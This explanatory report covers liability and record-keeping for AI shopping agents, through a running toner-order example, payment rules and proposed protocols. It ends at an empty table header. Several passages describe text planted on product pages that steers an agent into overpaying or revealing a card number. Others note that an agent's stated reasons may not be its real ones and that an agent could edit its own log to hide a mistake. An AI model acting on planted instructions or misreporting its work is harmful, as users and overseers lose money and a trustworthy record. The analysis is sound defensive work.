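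But the agent may also impose costs on the website and its other customers. Suppose these costs total $400, and the agent's provider could reduce them to $50 by spending $50 on safety. A provider with guaranteed access has little reason to spend that money, because other people bear the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer "certified delegation", under which a website may not refuse an agent merely because it is automated if the agent meets a standard for authorization, record-keeping, security and data use.

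| Who controls access | Gain to firm and provider | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website may refuse any agent | $0, because they don't build it | $0 | $0 |
| The user may send any agent | $200 | $400 | −$200 |
| The user may send a certified agent | $150 | $50 | $100 |

With other numbers, a different rule would be best. If the safety work cost $300, the firm and the provider would lose money on a certified agent and wouldn't build one. Zhang and Xu also find that control by the website works better where privacy, identity or harm to third parties matters most, while control by users works better where most of the value comes from the user's and the provider's work. Their simulations use illustrative values and don't estimate what happened between Amazon and Perplexity.

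The hold-up argument is also weaker when sellers compete. If one shop blocks the firm's agent, the agent can buy the same paper from another seller on the list, so the first shop loses a sale and has little power to demand a share. Shops could promise access in advance to attract agents. The argument is stronger for a marketplace that customers can't easily replace.

### The platforms' case for control

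Platforms have good reasons to want a say. An agent that holds many customers' passwords would be a valuable target for thieves. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store Amazon customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can use them from secure storage without seeing them. Automated shopping can also make hijacked accounts harder to detect, because a genuine customer's agent that logs in at 3 a.m. and buys five printers in a minute may look much like a thief's software.

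Service quality is a weaker reason for a website to forbid agents. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalized pages and show people products that don't fit their shopping history. But a customer who chooses an agent may prefer its recommendations. The seller has a better complaint when the agent buys the wrong toner, because the seller may have to handle the return.

Platforms also invest in payment security, fraud detection and the site itself, and may invest less if outside agents take much of the benefit. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its ads. Losing that income would be a cost to Amazon, but not a safety problem. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, so a ban on other companies' agents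 protects it from competition as well as from fraud.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Zhang and Xu would answer that a shopping agent has no claim of its own and only exercises the customer's. Comet fits both descriptions because it clicks the buttons for the customer but also helps choose the product, a choice Amazon would otherwise influence through its rankings and ads.

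Certified delegation would give each side something it wants, because an agent that met the standard could identify itself and keep its access. Without agreed rules, a provider has little reason to be open about its software, since an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. But somebody would have to write the standard. Amazon could use a strict one to keep rivals out, and providers would have reason to lobby for a weak one. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, leaves open whether the big platforms will agree on any rules for agents.

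## What has to be recorded to show who authorised what?

Under certified delegation, Zhang and Xu's compromise between users and websites, an agent would have to meet a record-keeping standard. The small firm needs good records even when a seller welcomes its agent, because settling a dispute over the $480 toner order depends on what the owner asked for. Sellers need them too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) that merchants lack an accepted way to prove that a cardholder authorized a payment an agent started.

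### The toner order, from its records

Suppose the firm disputes the toner order and has a full log of it. The details here are invented.

| Entry | What the log contains | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction | "Keep the printers supplied," from the owner on June 1 | Whether buying toner was part of the job |
| 2. Limits in force | $500 an order, $2,000 a month, listed sellers; no rule on brands or delivery | Whether the order was an overstep |
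| 3. The agent's reading | "Toner low, usual brand delayed, treat as urgent" | Whether the agent misread the task |
| 4. Options it saw | Usual brand, $390, six days; substitute, $440, three days; substitute, $480, overnight | Whether a better choice was available |
| 5. Approval | None required and none requested | How much the agent decided alone |
| 6. Terms accepted | The seller's terms, version 3: no refunds on opened toner | Whether the firm can return it |
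| 7. Result | $480 charged; delivery next morning; owner opened the confirmation at 9:05 | What the firm lost, and whether it ratified the order |

The firm's stock list shows two unopened cartridges, about a month's supply. The usual brand would have arrived in plenty of time, so the agent's mistake was to treat low stock as urgent. Without entries 3 and 4, the firm would have only a record of an order within the limits and a complaint about it. Different entries could have shifted the blame. If the owner had written "we can't run out this week", the agent's choice would look reasonable. If the seller's page had falsely listed the usual brand as discontinued, the firm could complain to the seller.

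Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises providers and merchants to keep a retrievable record of what the consumer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions. According to the guide, a voice prompt or a checked box is not enough. It also recommends defining how much discretion the agent has over anything the user did not specify, which is the main gap in entry 2.

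The log should record the limits in force when the agent placed the order, because a settings page normally shows only the current ones. This history would matter more under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would let consumers change at any time which purchases need their confirmation, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). If the merchant pays the agent's provider for proposing a contract, the consumer would have to confirm it whatever their settings. The log would therefore need to show both the setting and any such payment.

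Entry 4 should include each page as the agent received it, because anyone who planted text on a page could later delete it. Entry 3 is more useful if the agent writes it before ordering, since an explanation written after a complaint could be an excuse.

The log also has to identify the software that acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' AI agents to speed up the internet connection. Months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no company recognizes the one that approved the change. For the toner order, the log should name the model version and any other AI agent that took part.

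### How a log reveals later changes

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed a record and that nobody has changed the record since. If the owner signs the limits, the provider can't later change a $500 limit to $5,000 without invalidating the signature. But a signature on one entry doesn't show whether someone has deleted another.

Linked digests can reveal this. As in AP2, a digest changes if anyone alters the record, but in a linked log each digest also depends on the one before it:

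dₙ = H(entry n, dₙ₋₁)

H is the function that computes the digest. If the provider edits entry 3 to remove the word "urgent", d₃ changes, and so does every later digest up to d₇, because each depends on the one before it. Anyone who saved the original d₇ can recompute the chain and see that the final digest no longer matches. Deleting or reordering entries has the same effect.

Someone has to hold d₇ outside the provider's control, because a provider that controls the whole log could edit entry 3 and recompute all the later digests. The software could send d₇ to the firm and the seller as soon as the order is complete. Even then, the chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since that moment. An entry could have been false from the start, and the chain can't show an event that nobody logged.

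Digests also let a firm disclose part of a log. The software computes a digest for each entry and links the digests instead of the entries. The firm can then give an arbitrator entry 2 in full and only digests for the other six. The arbitrator can confirm that entry 2 belongs to the original log without reading the owner's messages.

A digest alone doesn't hide a short entry. There are only 50,000 possible amounts from one cent to $500, so a computer could try them all almost instantly and find the one whose digest matches. The software therefore adds a long random number to each entry before computing its digest, and the firm reveals that number only with the entry.

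*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of selective disclosure in which a compliance auditor sees only an agent's identifier and its owner's, not how the agent is built or how well it performs. In a dispute, though, the party choosing what to reveal may leave out what hurts its case. A firm could disclose the $500 limit and withhold a message from last year praising the same substitute toner. An arbitrator would need the power to order disclosure of more entries.

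### Publishing authority before the deal

A log helps after a purchase, but a seller who knew the firm's limits beforehand could refuse an order that exceeded them. Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry for this purpose, as part of a wider plan for legal entities run by AI. An entry might state that the agent can deal in one class of assets but not another, commit its principal to no more than $10,000, and operate only in a certain market and until a certain date.

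The registry would link each permission to a cryptographic key. The agent would sign its order with the matching secret key, and the seller's software would check the signature and the limits. An order outside the agent's authority would fail this check, much as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit. Arbel and colleagues estimate that a check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds, and compare the system to the certificates that let browsers verify websites. The seller wouldn't normally learn the owner's name, though a court or investigator could obtain it.

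Arbel and colleagues argue that this would avoid many disputes over actual and apparent authority, which often depend on facts the seller can't see. They are probably right about the firm's $620 order. A seller who could have checked the $500 limit in a fraction of a second would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the limit was higher. The registry would make private limits effective against sellers, which Germany's commercial register can't do for most limits on a Prokura.

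The $480 toner order would still pass verification. An order that takes the firm over its $2,000 monthly budget might pass too, unless the registry also recorded the firm's spending as it happened, which could show every seller how much the firm buys. Sellers can also learn from a public limit how much they can charge. If the owner lowers the limit but forgets to update the registry, a seller could reasonably rely on the old figure.

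Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough businesses would join voluntarily. Checking agents costs money and may turn away customers, and a seller who doesn't check can later plead ignorance. They would eventually require agents to register and businesses to check them. Businesses that failed to check would face penalties, which might include joint liability. They also suggest a lighter version limited to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, which probably wouldn't cover purchases of office supplies.

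Ramil and colleagues propose a system that doesn't depend on a state registrar. Each agent carries a credential that ties it to a human owner. In their example, Alice's agent may make trades of up to $50,000 during 2025. The agent's identity also includes a digest of the AI model and measurements of its behavior. If the agent's records list a maximum response time of 200 milliseconds but it takes 220, the system flags the difference because someone may have swapped the model, though an overloaded server could also explain the delay.

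Thousands of agents may run the same model, so the model's digest isn't enough to identify an agent. Each agent also has its own identifier and secret key. Alice, the owner, has an identifier too, but a seller who wants to sue her needs her legal name and address. Someone must therefore check who she is, and Arbel and colleagues would give this job to a public registry.

### The Legal Context Protocol

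Neither system records the terms an agent accepts. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit arbitration provider, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 to record them. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among the contributors. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) describes a division of work in which payment protocols record what was paid, identity systems record who acted, and the new protocol records the terms, the governing law and how to resolve a dispute.

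A purchase under the protocol works as follows, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*:

1. The agent retrieves the seller's terms and checks them against a digest the seller has quoted.
2. If the terms are acceptable, the agent goes ahead, and the payment record includes the digest.
3. The firm and the seller each keep a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either can recompute the digest from its own copy and compare it with the one in the payment record.

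If the seller later claimed that its terms had always required the buyer to pay for return shipping, the firm could show that version 3 contained no such requirement.

The Legal Context Protocol's specification, *The Standard*, requires a seller only to publish a small file with a link to its terms. The digest and a field for explicit acceptance are optional. The specification also lets an agent reuse a saved copy of the file for up to 24 hours. If the seller moves to new terms during that time and hasn't published a digest, the agent might keep the old terms while the seller insists on the new ones.

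PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol also halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the AAA describes it as an audit trail that does not block a deal. The buyer's own software could use the published terms to decide when to pause. A standard dispute-resolution clause can carry its own digest, so the firm could list the clauses it accepts and have ordinary code send any other clause to the owner, without the AI model having to interpret it.

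### Duties to keep logs

The best-known logging duty is in the EU AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and other articles require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties don't yet apply. An amendment effective July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. Those systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for the whole act to apply.

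An agent that buys office supplies is not in any of the act's high-risk categories, so the firm will probably have no duty under Article 12 even then. An agent that also screened job applicants would fall into one of them. The required logs are mainly meant to help identify risks and monitor how a system works, so they might not include the owner's instruction or the terms the agent accepted. Six months is also a short time to keep logs for a contract dispute, because in most American states a party to a sale of goods has four years to sue.

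More general record-keeping duties already apply. Tax rules require businesses to keep invoices, but not the offers an agent rejected. In American federal courts, a party that can foresee a lawsuit has to preserve relevant electronic records, but it doesn't have to create them. Under section 8 of UETA, a seller can't enforce an electronic record against a buyer if the seller prevented the buyer from storing or printing it, so sellers have a reason to let a buyer's agent keep a copy of the terms.

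Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is considering more specific guidance and in October 2026 asked companies for evidence on 30 points about AI agents. These include logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, records that reveal tampering, and audit trails that show whose data the agent used (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The regulator plans to use the answers in its guidance and a statutory code, so the list indicates possible future rules but creates no new duty.

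### What a complete log leaves unknown

A signed mandate, as Wagman noted, can't prove that the agent understood it. Similarly, the AAA states in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that its own protocol does not solve "hallucinations, model mistakes, or agent authority problems".

Entry 3 in the toner log is the least reliable, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The agent wrote that it treated the order as urgent, but it may have chosen the substitute because the seller's page called it a "top pick". Arbel and colleagues similarly note that AI systems might not know their own goals any better than people do.

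With the saved inputs, an expert could run a better test by giving the same model the same instruction and pages 50 times, then 50 more times without the words "top pick". If the agent bought the substitute 45 times in the first set and 5 times in the second, those words strongly influenced its choices. The result would still not prove what caused the original order, and the test would be impossible if the provider no longer had that version of the model.

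The log also can't show a preference the owner never expressed, so an arbitrator may still have to decide what a reasonable agent should have inferred.

### Who keeps the log, and at what cost

Storage is cheap for one firm. Suppose its agent places 23 orders a month and saves 30 web pages of 2 megabytes each for every order. The firm would store about 1.4 gigabytes a month, or 66 gigabytes over four years, which fits on an inexpensive memory stick. A provider with a million such customers would have to store 66 million gigabytes. The firm would probably spend more on having someone read the log than on storing it, and that time could easily cost more than the $90 difference between the two brands of toner.

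A full log also creates privacy problems. It may contain employees' names, the prices a firm pays its suppliers, and emails the agent read while looking for a toner preference. Data protection law in Britain and the EU generally requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, which conflicts with saving everything in case of a dispute. A firm could delete routine entries after the return period and keep the full log only for large or disputed orders. Keeping only the digests of deleted entries wouldn't help, because nobody can reconstruct an entry from its digest.

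Control of the records may matter more than their cost. The firm has its instruction and the seller has its terms, but the provider may hold the only copy of the agent's interpretation and the options it saw. If something goes wrong, the provider might also be to blame. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* calls for terms that neither party controls, and the same principle should apply to the agent's records. The firm could ask for the right to export its log and for automatic delivery of the final digest after each order. Ordinary code should write the log, because an agent that can edit its own history could remove evidence of a mistake.

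### The case for new legal infrastructure

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and the law professor David Hoffman argue that market forces probably won't produce the rules and records that transactions by AI agents need. The AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarizes their argument. Ordinary online commerce became dependable because people were there to consent and take responsibility, and because businesses could rely on established legal and practical systems. AI agents act faster and with less human involvement. If nobody builds equivalent systems for them, courts and regulators will apply doctrines designed for other situations, with expensive and inconsistent results. McCormack and Hoffman want the companies that build these agents to help design the systems before that happens.

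One of their better reasons is scale, because a provider's faulty update could make agents at thousands of firms waste money by misunderstanding "urgent", while a clerk who made the same mistake would affect only one. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which introduces a podcast with the two authors, lists class actions over such repeated errors among the likely results. It also mentions payments that can't be reversed, including some made with stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. A firm that pays this way can't ask its card issuer to return the money, so it has more need to prove its case.

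The argument is weaker as a criticism of existing law. UETA already allows software to form contracts, and the AAA's own introduction to its protocol describes settled law as supporting new markets. Hoffman observes courts have usually adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time, and the podcast leaves open whether that will be enough. The AAA also has an interest in the answer, because clearer arbitration terms could bring it more cases.

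Better records won't always help the firm that keeps them. If the owner opened the confirmation at 9:05 and then used the toner without objecting, the log that exposed the agent's mistake would also help the seller prove ratification and keep the $480.

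## Who bears the loss on a purchase the user did not want?

Good records help a buyer only if some rule grants a refund based on them. When a buyer pays by card, the buyer's bank pays the seller and charges the buyer, who can then ask the bank to reverse the charge. Payment rules determine whether the buyer, the bank or the seller bears the loss. These rules are separate from contract law, so a buyer who gets a charge reversed may still owe the seller the price if the sale was binding.

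Payment rules protect consumers more than businesses. Suppose a household gave its agent the same limits as the small firm and had the same three disputes. The agent placed a $620 order despite a $500 limit, bought $480 of substitute toner with overnight delivery, and overpaid for a case of paper because of text planted on a product page.

### Credit cards in the United States

Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card at $50, and the card issuer has to prove that a disputed use was authorized. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a use is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder made it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. State law determines whether the authority existed.

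Under the comments, a cardholder who gives her card to a relative or coworker is liable for that person's charges even if they exceed the authority she gave, unless she has told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. An agent with a saved card is in much the same position as the relative or coworker, so the household would probably owe the full $620.

In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its card to buy jet fuel for its executives' flights but not for charter flights. He charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights anyway. A federal appeals court held the company liable because the fuel sellers had no reason to doubt his authority. The limit depended on the purpose of the purchase, which sellers could not tell from the card. A limit to "office supplies" has the same weakness.

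Paying the bill can also create authority. In a later appeals case published by FindLaw, both sides agreed that an employee had neither actual nor implied authority to use her firm's American Express card, so they disputed only apparent authority. The court held that a firm could create such authority by repeatedly paying the statements without objecting. A household that pays for its agent's odd purchases for three months will have a harder time disputing similar purchases in the fourth month.

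The cardholder has to notify the issuer to cut off liability for later charges, because telling the agent to stop isn't enough. The issuer also has to be able to distinguish the agent's charges from the household's. A payment token with its own number, like the ones in ChatGPT Wallet, makes this easy. If the agent uses a card number saved in a browser, the household may have to replace the card.

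The toner order is the household's weakest case. The agent had authority to buy toner, and the household benefits from the purchase if it uses the toner. According to the CFPB's comments, an issuer investigating a claim may compare the purchase with earlier ones and check where the goods went. Toner from a familiar seller, delivered to the household's address, would look normal on both counts.

The planted text gives the household a better argument, because the comments treat a transaction as unauthorized if someone obtained the card, "or otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". The household could argue that whoever planted the text initiated the purchase through fraud. The bank could answer that the household's own agent placed the order and that the household received some paper. The household would have a stronger case if the text had made the agent reveal the card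 number and a thief had then used it. The cardholder doesn't owe even the $50 for an unauthorized internet order placed using only the card number and other details on the card.

If the seller wrote the text, a separate federal rule may help the consumer. Once she has tried in good faith to settle the dispute with the seller, she can raise many of the same complaints against the card issuer and withhold what she still owes on the purchase. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and be made in her state or within 100 miles of her home, and the location test is hard to apply to online purchases.

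The $50 cap covers firms too. An issuer that provides ten or more cards for a firm's employees may agree on different terms with the firm, but under the comments it can't use this exception with a business that has only three employees. A small firm therefore probably has the same cap and the same difficulty with oversteps as a household.

### Debit cards and the meaning of "person"

Regulation E, the federal rule for electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, covers debit cards. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E* quotes the rule's definition of an unauthorized transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and without benefit to the consumer. The definition does not mention apparent authority. That omission seems to favor the consumer, because an agent with a $500 limit had no actual authority to spend $620, even if the seller believed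 it did.

An exclusion removes most of that advantage. A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it an access device, such as a card or a code, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorized to make transfers. Under an official comment, a consumer who lets someone make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given.

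A household can't win simply by showing that an AI agent isn't a person. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. An AI agent is neither, so the exclusion, which refers to transfers by a person, might not cover an agent's transfers. But a transfer counts as unauthorized in the first place only if a person other than the consumer made it.

If the agent is the household's tool, like a banking app, the household itself initiated the transfer. If the agent's provider initiated it through its software, a person did act, because a company is a person under the rule. But the household had given that company the means of access, so the exclusion applies. In both cases, the household pays for the $620 order.

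The household could try to combine the helpful parts of each argument by saying that the provider initiated the transfer but never received an access device. This is more plausible if the agent used a token and never saw the card number. But an access device includes any "other means of access" to the account that the consumer may use to initiate transfers, and a token that lets an agent pay from the account at the household's request looks much like one. If the argument succeeded, the household's share of the loss would depend mainly on how promptly it reported the problem, and the bank could not increase that share on the ground that the household chose its agent carelessly.

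A purchase caused by planted text is harder to dispute on a debit card than on a credit card. Bankers Compliance, which advises banks, says a customer who enters her details and presses "pay now" has authorized the payment even if someone tricked her. By the same reasoning, the payment would still be authorized if someone tricked her software instead. This is only a compliance firm's reading, but it fits the definition, since the person who planted the text never accessed the account.

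Regulation E would not protect the small firm, because it covers accounts set up mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The firm's rights on a business debit card would depend on its contract with the bank and on state law.

### What banks tell their customers

Large American banks have responded to this uncertainty by keeping agents out of accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that JPMorgan Chase also planned to block them. Bank of America said its restriction would last while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorizes, and that it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. The banks also have a commercial motive, because agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

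Citi (2026) added a section on AI agents to its online user agreement in November. In it, Citi warns customers against letting a third party's agent into its website or app. If a customer does, Citi will treat whatever the agent does as authorized, even if the agent misreads the customer's instructions or exceeds the authority the customer gave it. Citi will also treat as authorized the actions of anyone who later obtains leaked login details. Under an update to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat a request from an AI tool as if it came directly from the customer.

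These terms cover access to online banking and don't directly govern an agent that uses a card at a shop. They also can't override federal law. Citi makes customers responsible for an agent's errors "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", and the statute behind Regulation E voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights. Citi has a weak case for holding customers responsible when details leak, because a customer hasn't given a password to a thief who finds it.

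California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). In June, Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's financial regulator, said she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows, according to Pizzolato's *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (2026). Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

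### Europe and Britain

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. She may consent to a series of payments in advance, and she and the bank can agree on a spending limit for a card. If the household had set a €500 limit with its bank and the bank paid out €620, the household could argue strongly that it never consented to the payment. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If the limit existed only in the agent's settings, the bank would see a properly authenticated payment and would probably refuse a refund.

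When a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. A record of the card's use does not necessarily prove authorization. These rules help a customer who knows nothing about a payment more than one who admits that she let an agent shop for her. Customers also lose protection if they are grossly negligent, and a bank might argue that a customer was grossly negligent if she gave an agent her banking password against the bank's terms.

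PSD2 also allows refunds for some authorized payments initiated by or through the seller, as card payments usually are. The customer must have authorized the payment without knowing the exact amount, and the amount must exceed what she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending and the circumstances. She has eight weeks to ask for her money back. A household that signed a mandate for up to €500 of paper might use this rule to recover €480 paid for paper worth €50. The bank would reply that the agent had approved an exact price at the checkout. A court would then have to decide whether the household's general approval or the agent's specific one counted as the authorization.

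Britain kept most of these rules when it left the EU and has others that may help. When someone buys an item costing more than £100 and up to £30,000 with a credit card, the lender shares the seller's liability for a breach of contract or a false statement. That would help if the seller planted false text. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. That rule doesn't cover card payments, and its drafters were thinking of people being deceived, so a household whose software was deceived might not qualify.

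For the unwanted toner, the best remedy in both places is the right under consumer law to cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. In the order log, the substitute cost $440 with ordinary delivery and $480 overnight. The seller would have to refund $440 but could keep the extra $40 for overnight delivery, and the household would usually pay the return postage. If that costs $15, the household loses $55 instead of $480. The United States has no general right of this kind, so a household there would depend on the seller's returns policy.

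The EU plans to replace much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, and negotiators agreed on its main terms in November 2025. Banks would have to refund customers who fell for a fraudster posing as their bank. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would, in some cases, have to reimburse banks. The regulation has a long transition period, so PSD2 still governs purchases in December 2026. Even once it applies, the new refund would do little for the household, because product-page text that steers an agent toward expensive paper doesn't involve anyone posing as a bank.

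Businesses get less protection than consumers. PSD2 allows a bank and a business customer to agree to drop several of the protections, including the bank's burden of proof and the eight-week refund. In Britain, banks can't drop them for a business with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, so the small firm would probably keep them there. It would not have the 14-day right to cancel.

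### Why chargebacks fit misreadings badly

Apart from these laws, card networks have their own procedure for reversing payments, called a chargeback. The buyer complains to her bank, which chooses a reason from the network's list and sends the dispute to the seller's bank. The seller can accept the loss or send evidence, such as proof of delivery. If neither side concedes, the network decides.

Visa groups the reasons for a dispute into fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes. Authorization here means the card issuer's approval of the payment, so a seller who ignored a declined card would lose a dispute in this category. It does not cover the household's instructions to its agent, so if the issuer approved the $620 order, the household cannot use this category.

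Consumer disputes cover goods that never arrived, don't work or don't match their description, and refunds that a seller promised but didn't pay. The toner arrived, works and matches the seller's page. None of these categories covers a mistake made between the household's instruction and the agent's order. The household would do better to return the toner under the seller's policy and start a chargeback only if the promised refund doesn't come.

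Planted text fits the list if it falsely describes the product. A household that received ordinary paper after the page described it as "archival quality" could dispute the purchase as not matching the description. If the planted text was only an instruction to AI agents to rank this paper first, and the rest of the page was honest, the description was accurate and the household could not dispute the purchase on that ground.

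A buyer whose complaint fits no dispute category may falsely report the purchase as fraud. Online sellers normally bear the cost of fraud, so the seller could lose both the toner and the money. But if the card issuer authenticated the buyer, for example with a fingerprint check, the networks' rules often move the loss to the issuer. Better authentication of agents' purchases would therefore protect sellers and leave issuers paying for more false claims. FBT Gibbons expects disputes over who absorbs such losses to be the first major legal conflict in this area, and thinks card networks and payment processors may shape the market before courts or regulators do.

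### Visa's approach and the Clearing House panel

When Visa announced its partnership with OpenAI in June 2026, its chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, said the company would handle disputes by essentially the same rules as before. Visa will ask whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*). Forestell acknowledged that the rules might change for cases where both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem".

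The toner order is an in-between case. Forestell's answer was to prevent such problems by changing Visa's payment tokens and the data it collects with each purchase. More data would make it easier to prove that an agent broke a $500 limit, but Forestell did not say who would then pay. Visa also planned to let agents use cards only at merchants OpenAI had approved, and to have customers confirm each purchase during the test stage, according to Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (2026).

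Wagman reports that the terms of ChatGPT Wallet leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve customers' existing rights to dispute card charges. These terms keep the old categories in place. An American card issuer could be more generous, because the $50 in federal law is a maximum and, under the CFPB's comments, an issuer doesn't have to make the cardholder pay anything. A bank could advertise refunds for agents' mistakes to attract customers, although the new terms at Citi and Wells Fargo go in the opposite direction.

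Banks also lack the information to judge these disputes. In November 2026, a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). An enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Under that rule, the provider would bear the loss on the $620 order, but the rule doesn't settle who bears it for the toner, because the agent stayed within every instruction it had.

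### Placing the loss on whoever could prevent it most cheaply

Wagman describes a family vacation ruined by misreadings, even though every payment was authorized and every merchant delivered. She says the loss could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent obtained worse terms, the platform that ranked the options or the company that processed the payment. No rule now determines which of them bears it. She wants the industry to decide in advance, for example by asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

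In the economics of law, this idea goes back at least to 1970, when the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident losses should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents most cheaply. If that party expects to pay for accidents, it will take precautions as long as they cost less than the accidents do.

Under this test, three different parties might each bear part of the loss from the vacation. The provider could have checked the flight dates against the family's calendar with almost no effort. The family could have mentioned that it wanted to walk to the beach. The airline's agent could have pointed out that its counteroffer no longer included checked bags.

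Wagman's precedent is the liability shift for chip cards, which reached most American shops in October 2015. Before then, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit in a shop. Afterward, the loss fell on whichever side had failed to adopt chips. The shop's side paid if the customer's card had a chip but the shop could read only magnetic stripes, and the bank paid if it had issued a card without a chip. Each side could avoid the loss by buying known equipment, so both had a strong reason to upgrade.

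A similar rule would suit the $620 order. Card networks could require the agent's provider to send a signed spending limit with every purchase, and the wallet company to check it before paying. If the provider didn't send the $500 limit, the provider would bear the loss. If the wallet company received the limit and ignored it, the wallet company would bear the loss. As with chips, the records would show which had failed. Card networks would first have to bring providers under their rules, since the networks' existing contracts are mainly with banks and, through those banks, with sellers.

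The toner case is harder. Suppose an agent misreads one purchase in 200 and each misreading costs $30 on average, which is an average loss of 15 cents per purchase. If the provider can run a second automated check for 2 cents per purchase and prevent half the misreadings, the check prevents 7.5 cents of loss. A three-minute review by the user takes $3 worth of her time, far more than the loss it could prevent. On these invented figures, the provider should bear the loss.

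But suppose the household never wants overnight delivery and has not said so. Typing that instruction takes ten seconds, worth about 17 cents at the same rate, and might prevent the mistake on every later order. The household can then prevent the mistake most cheaply, at least from the second unwanted delivery onward.

If planted text caused the purchase, the person who wrote it should obviously pay but may be impossible to find. A marketplace can scan its pages once on behalf of every shopper, and a provider can make its agent harder to fool, but the household can do very little. If the seller wrote the text, the seller could most easily have prevented the loss by leaving it out.

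The main objection is that the test is expensive to apply. Anyone can check whether a shop had a chip reader, but finding the cheapest way to prevent a misreading takes an investigation that could easily cost more than the toner. A workable version would have to decide in advance who bears the loss for whole types of dispute, for instance by making providers pay for all misreadings up to some amount. That would be cheap to run but sometimes unfair to the provider, as when the household had never mentioned delivery.

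Such a rule would also invite false claims. A household that finds cheaper toner the next day could say that its agent had misread its instructions, and this would be hard to disprove. Requiring the household to return the goods and pay the postage would discourage such claims, but it wouldn't work for flights or other purchases that can't be returned.

Users would ultimately pay for the protection. With 23 purchases a month, the misreadings in the example cost $3.45 per user, which is noticeable next to a $20 subscription. The second check would reduce that to about $2.19, including the cost of checking. That saving is the incentive Wagman wants to create, and she adds that companies can price and insure a risk once they know who bears it. Careful users would still subsidize careless ones, unless providers charged users according to their records, as car insurers do.

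It is also unclear who would adopt the rule. Wagman thinks private standards work well for identity and payment data, because everyone gains from compatible systems, but badly for liability, because each company involved would rather another bore the loss. The card networks could impose the chip rule because they controlled both sides' contracts. They have less power over AI providers, and the households that would benefit most take no part in the negotiations.

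The table shows the likely results for a household that set its limit only in the agent's settings and did not approve the order. It does not cover any claim against the agent's provider under current law.

| Dispute | US credit card | US debit card | EU and UK | Cheapest preventer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
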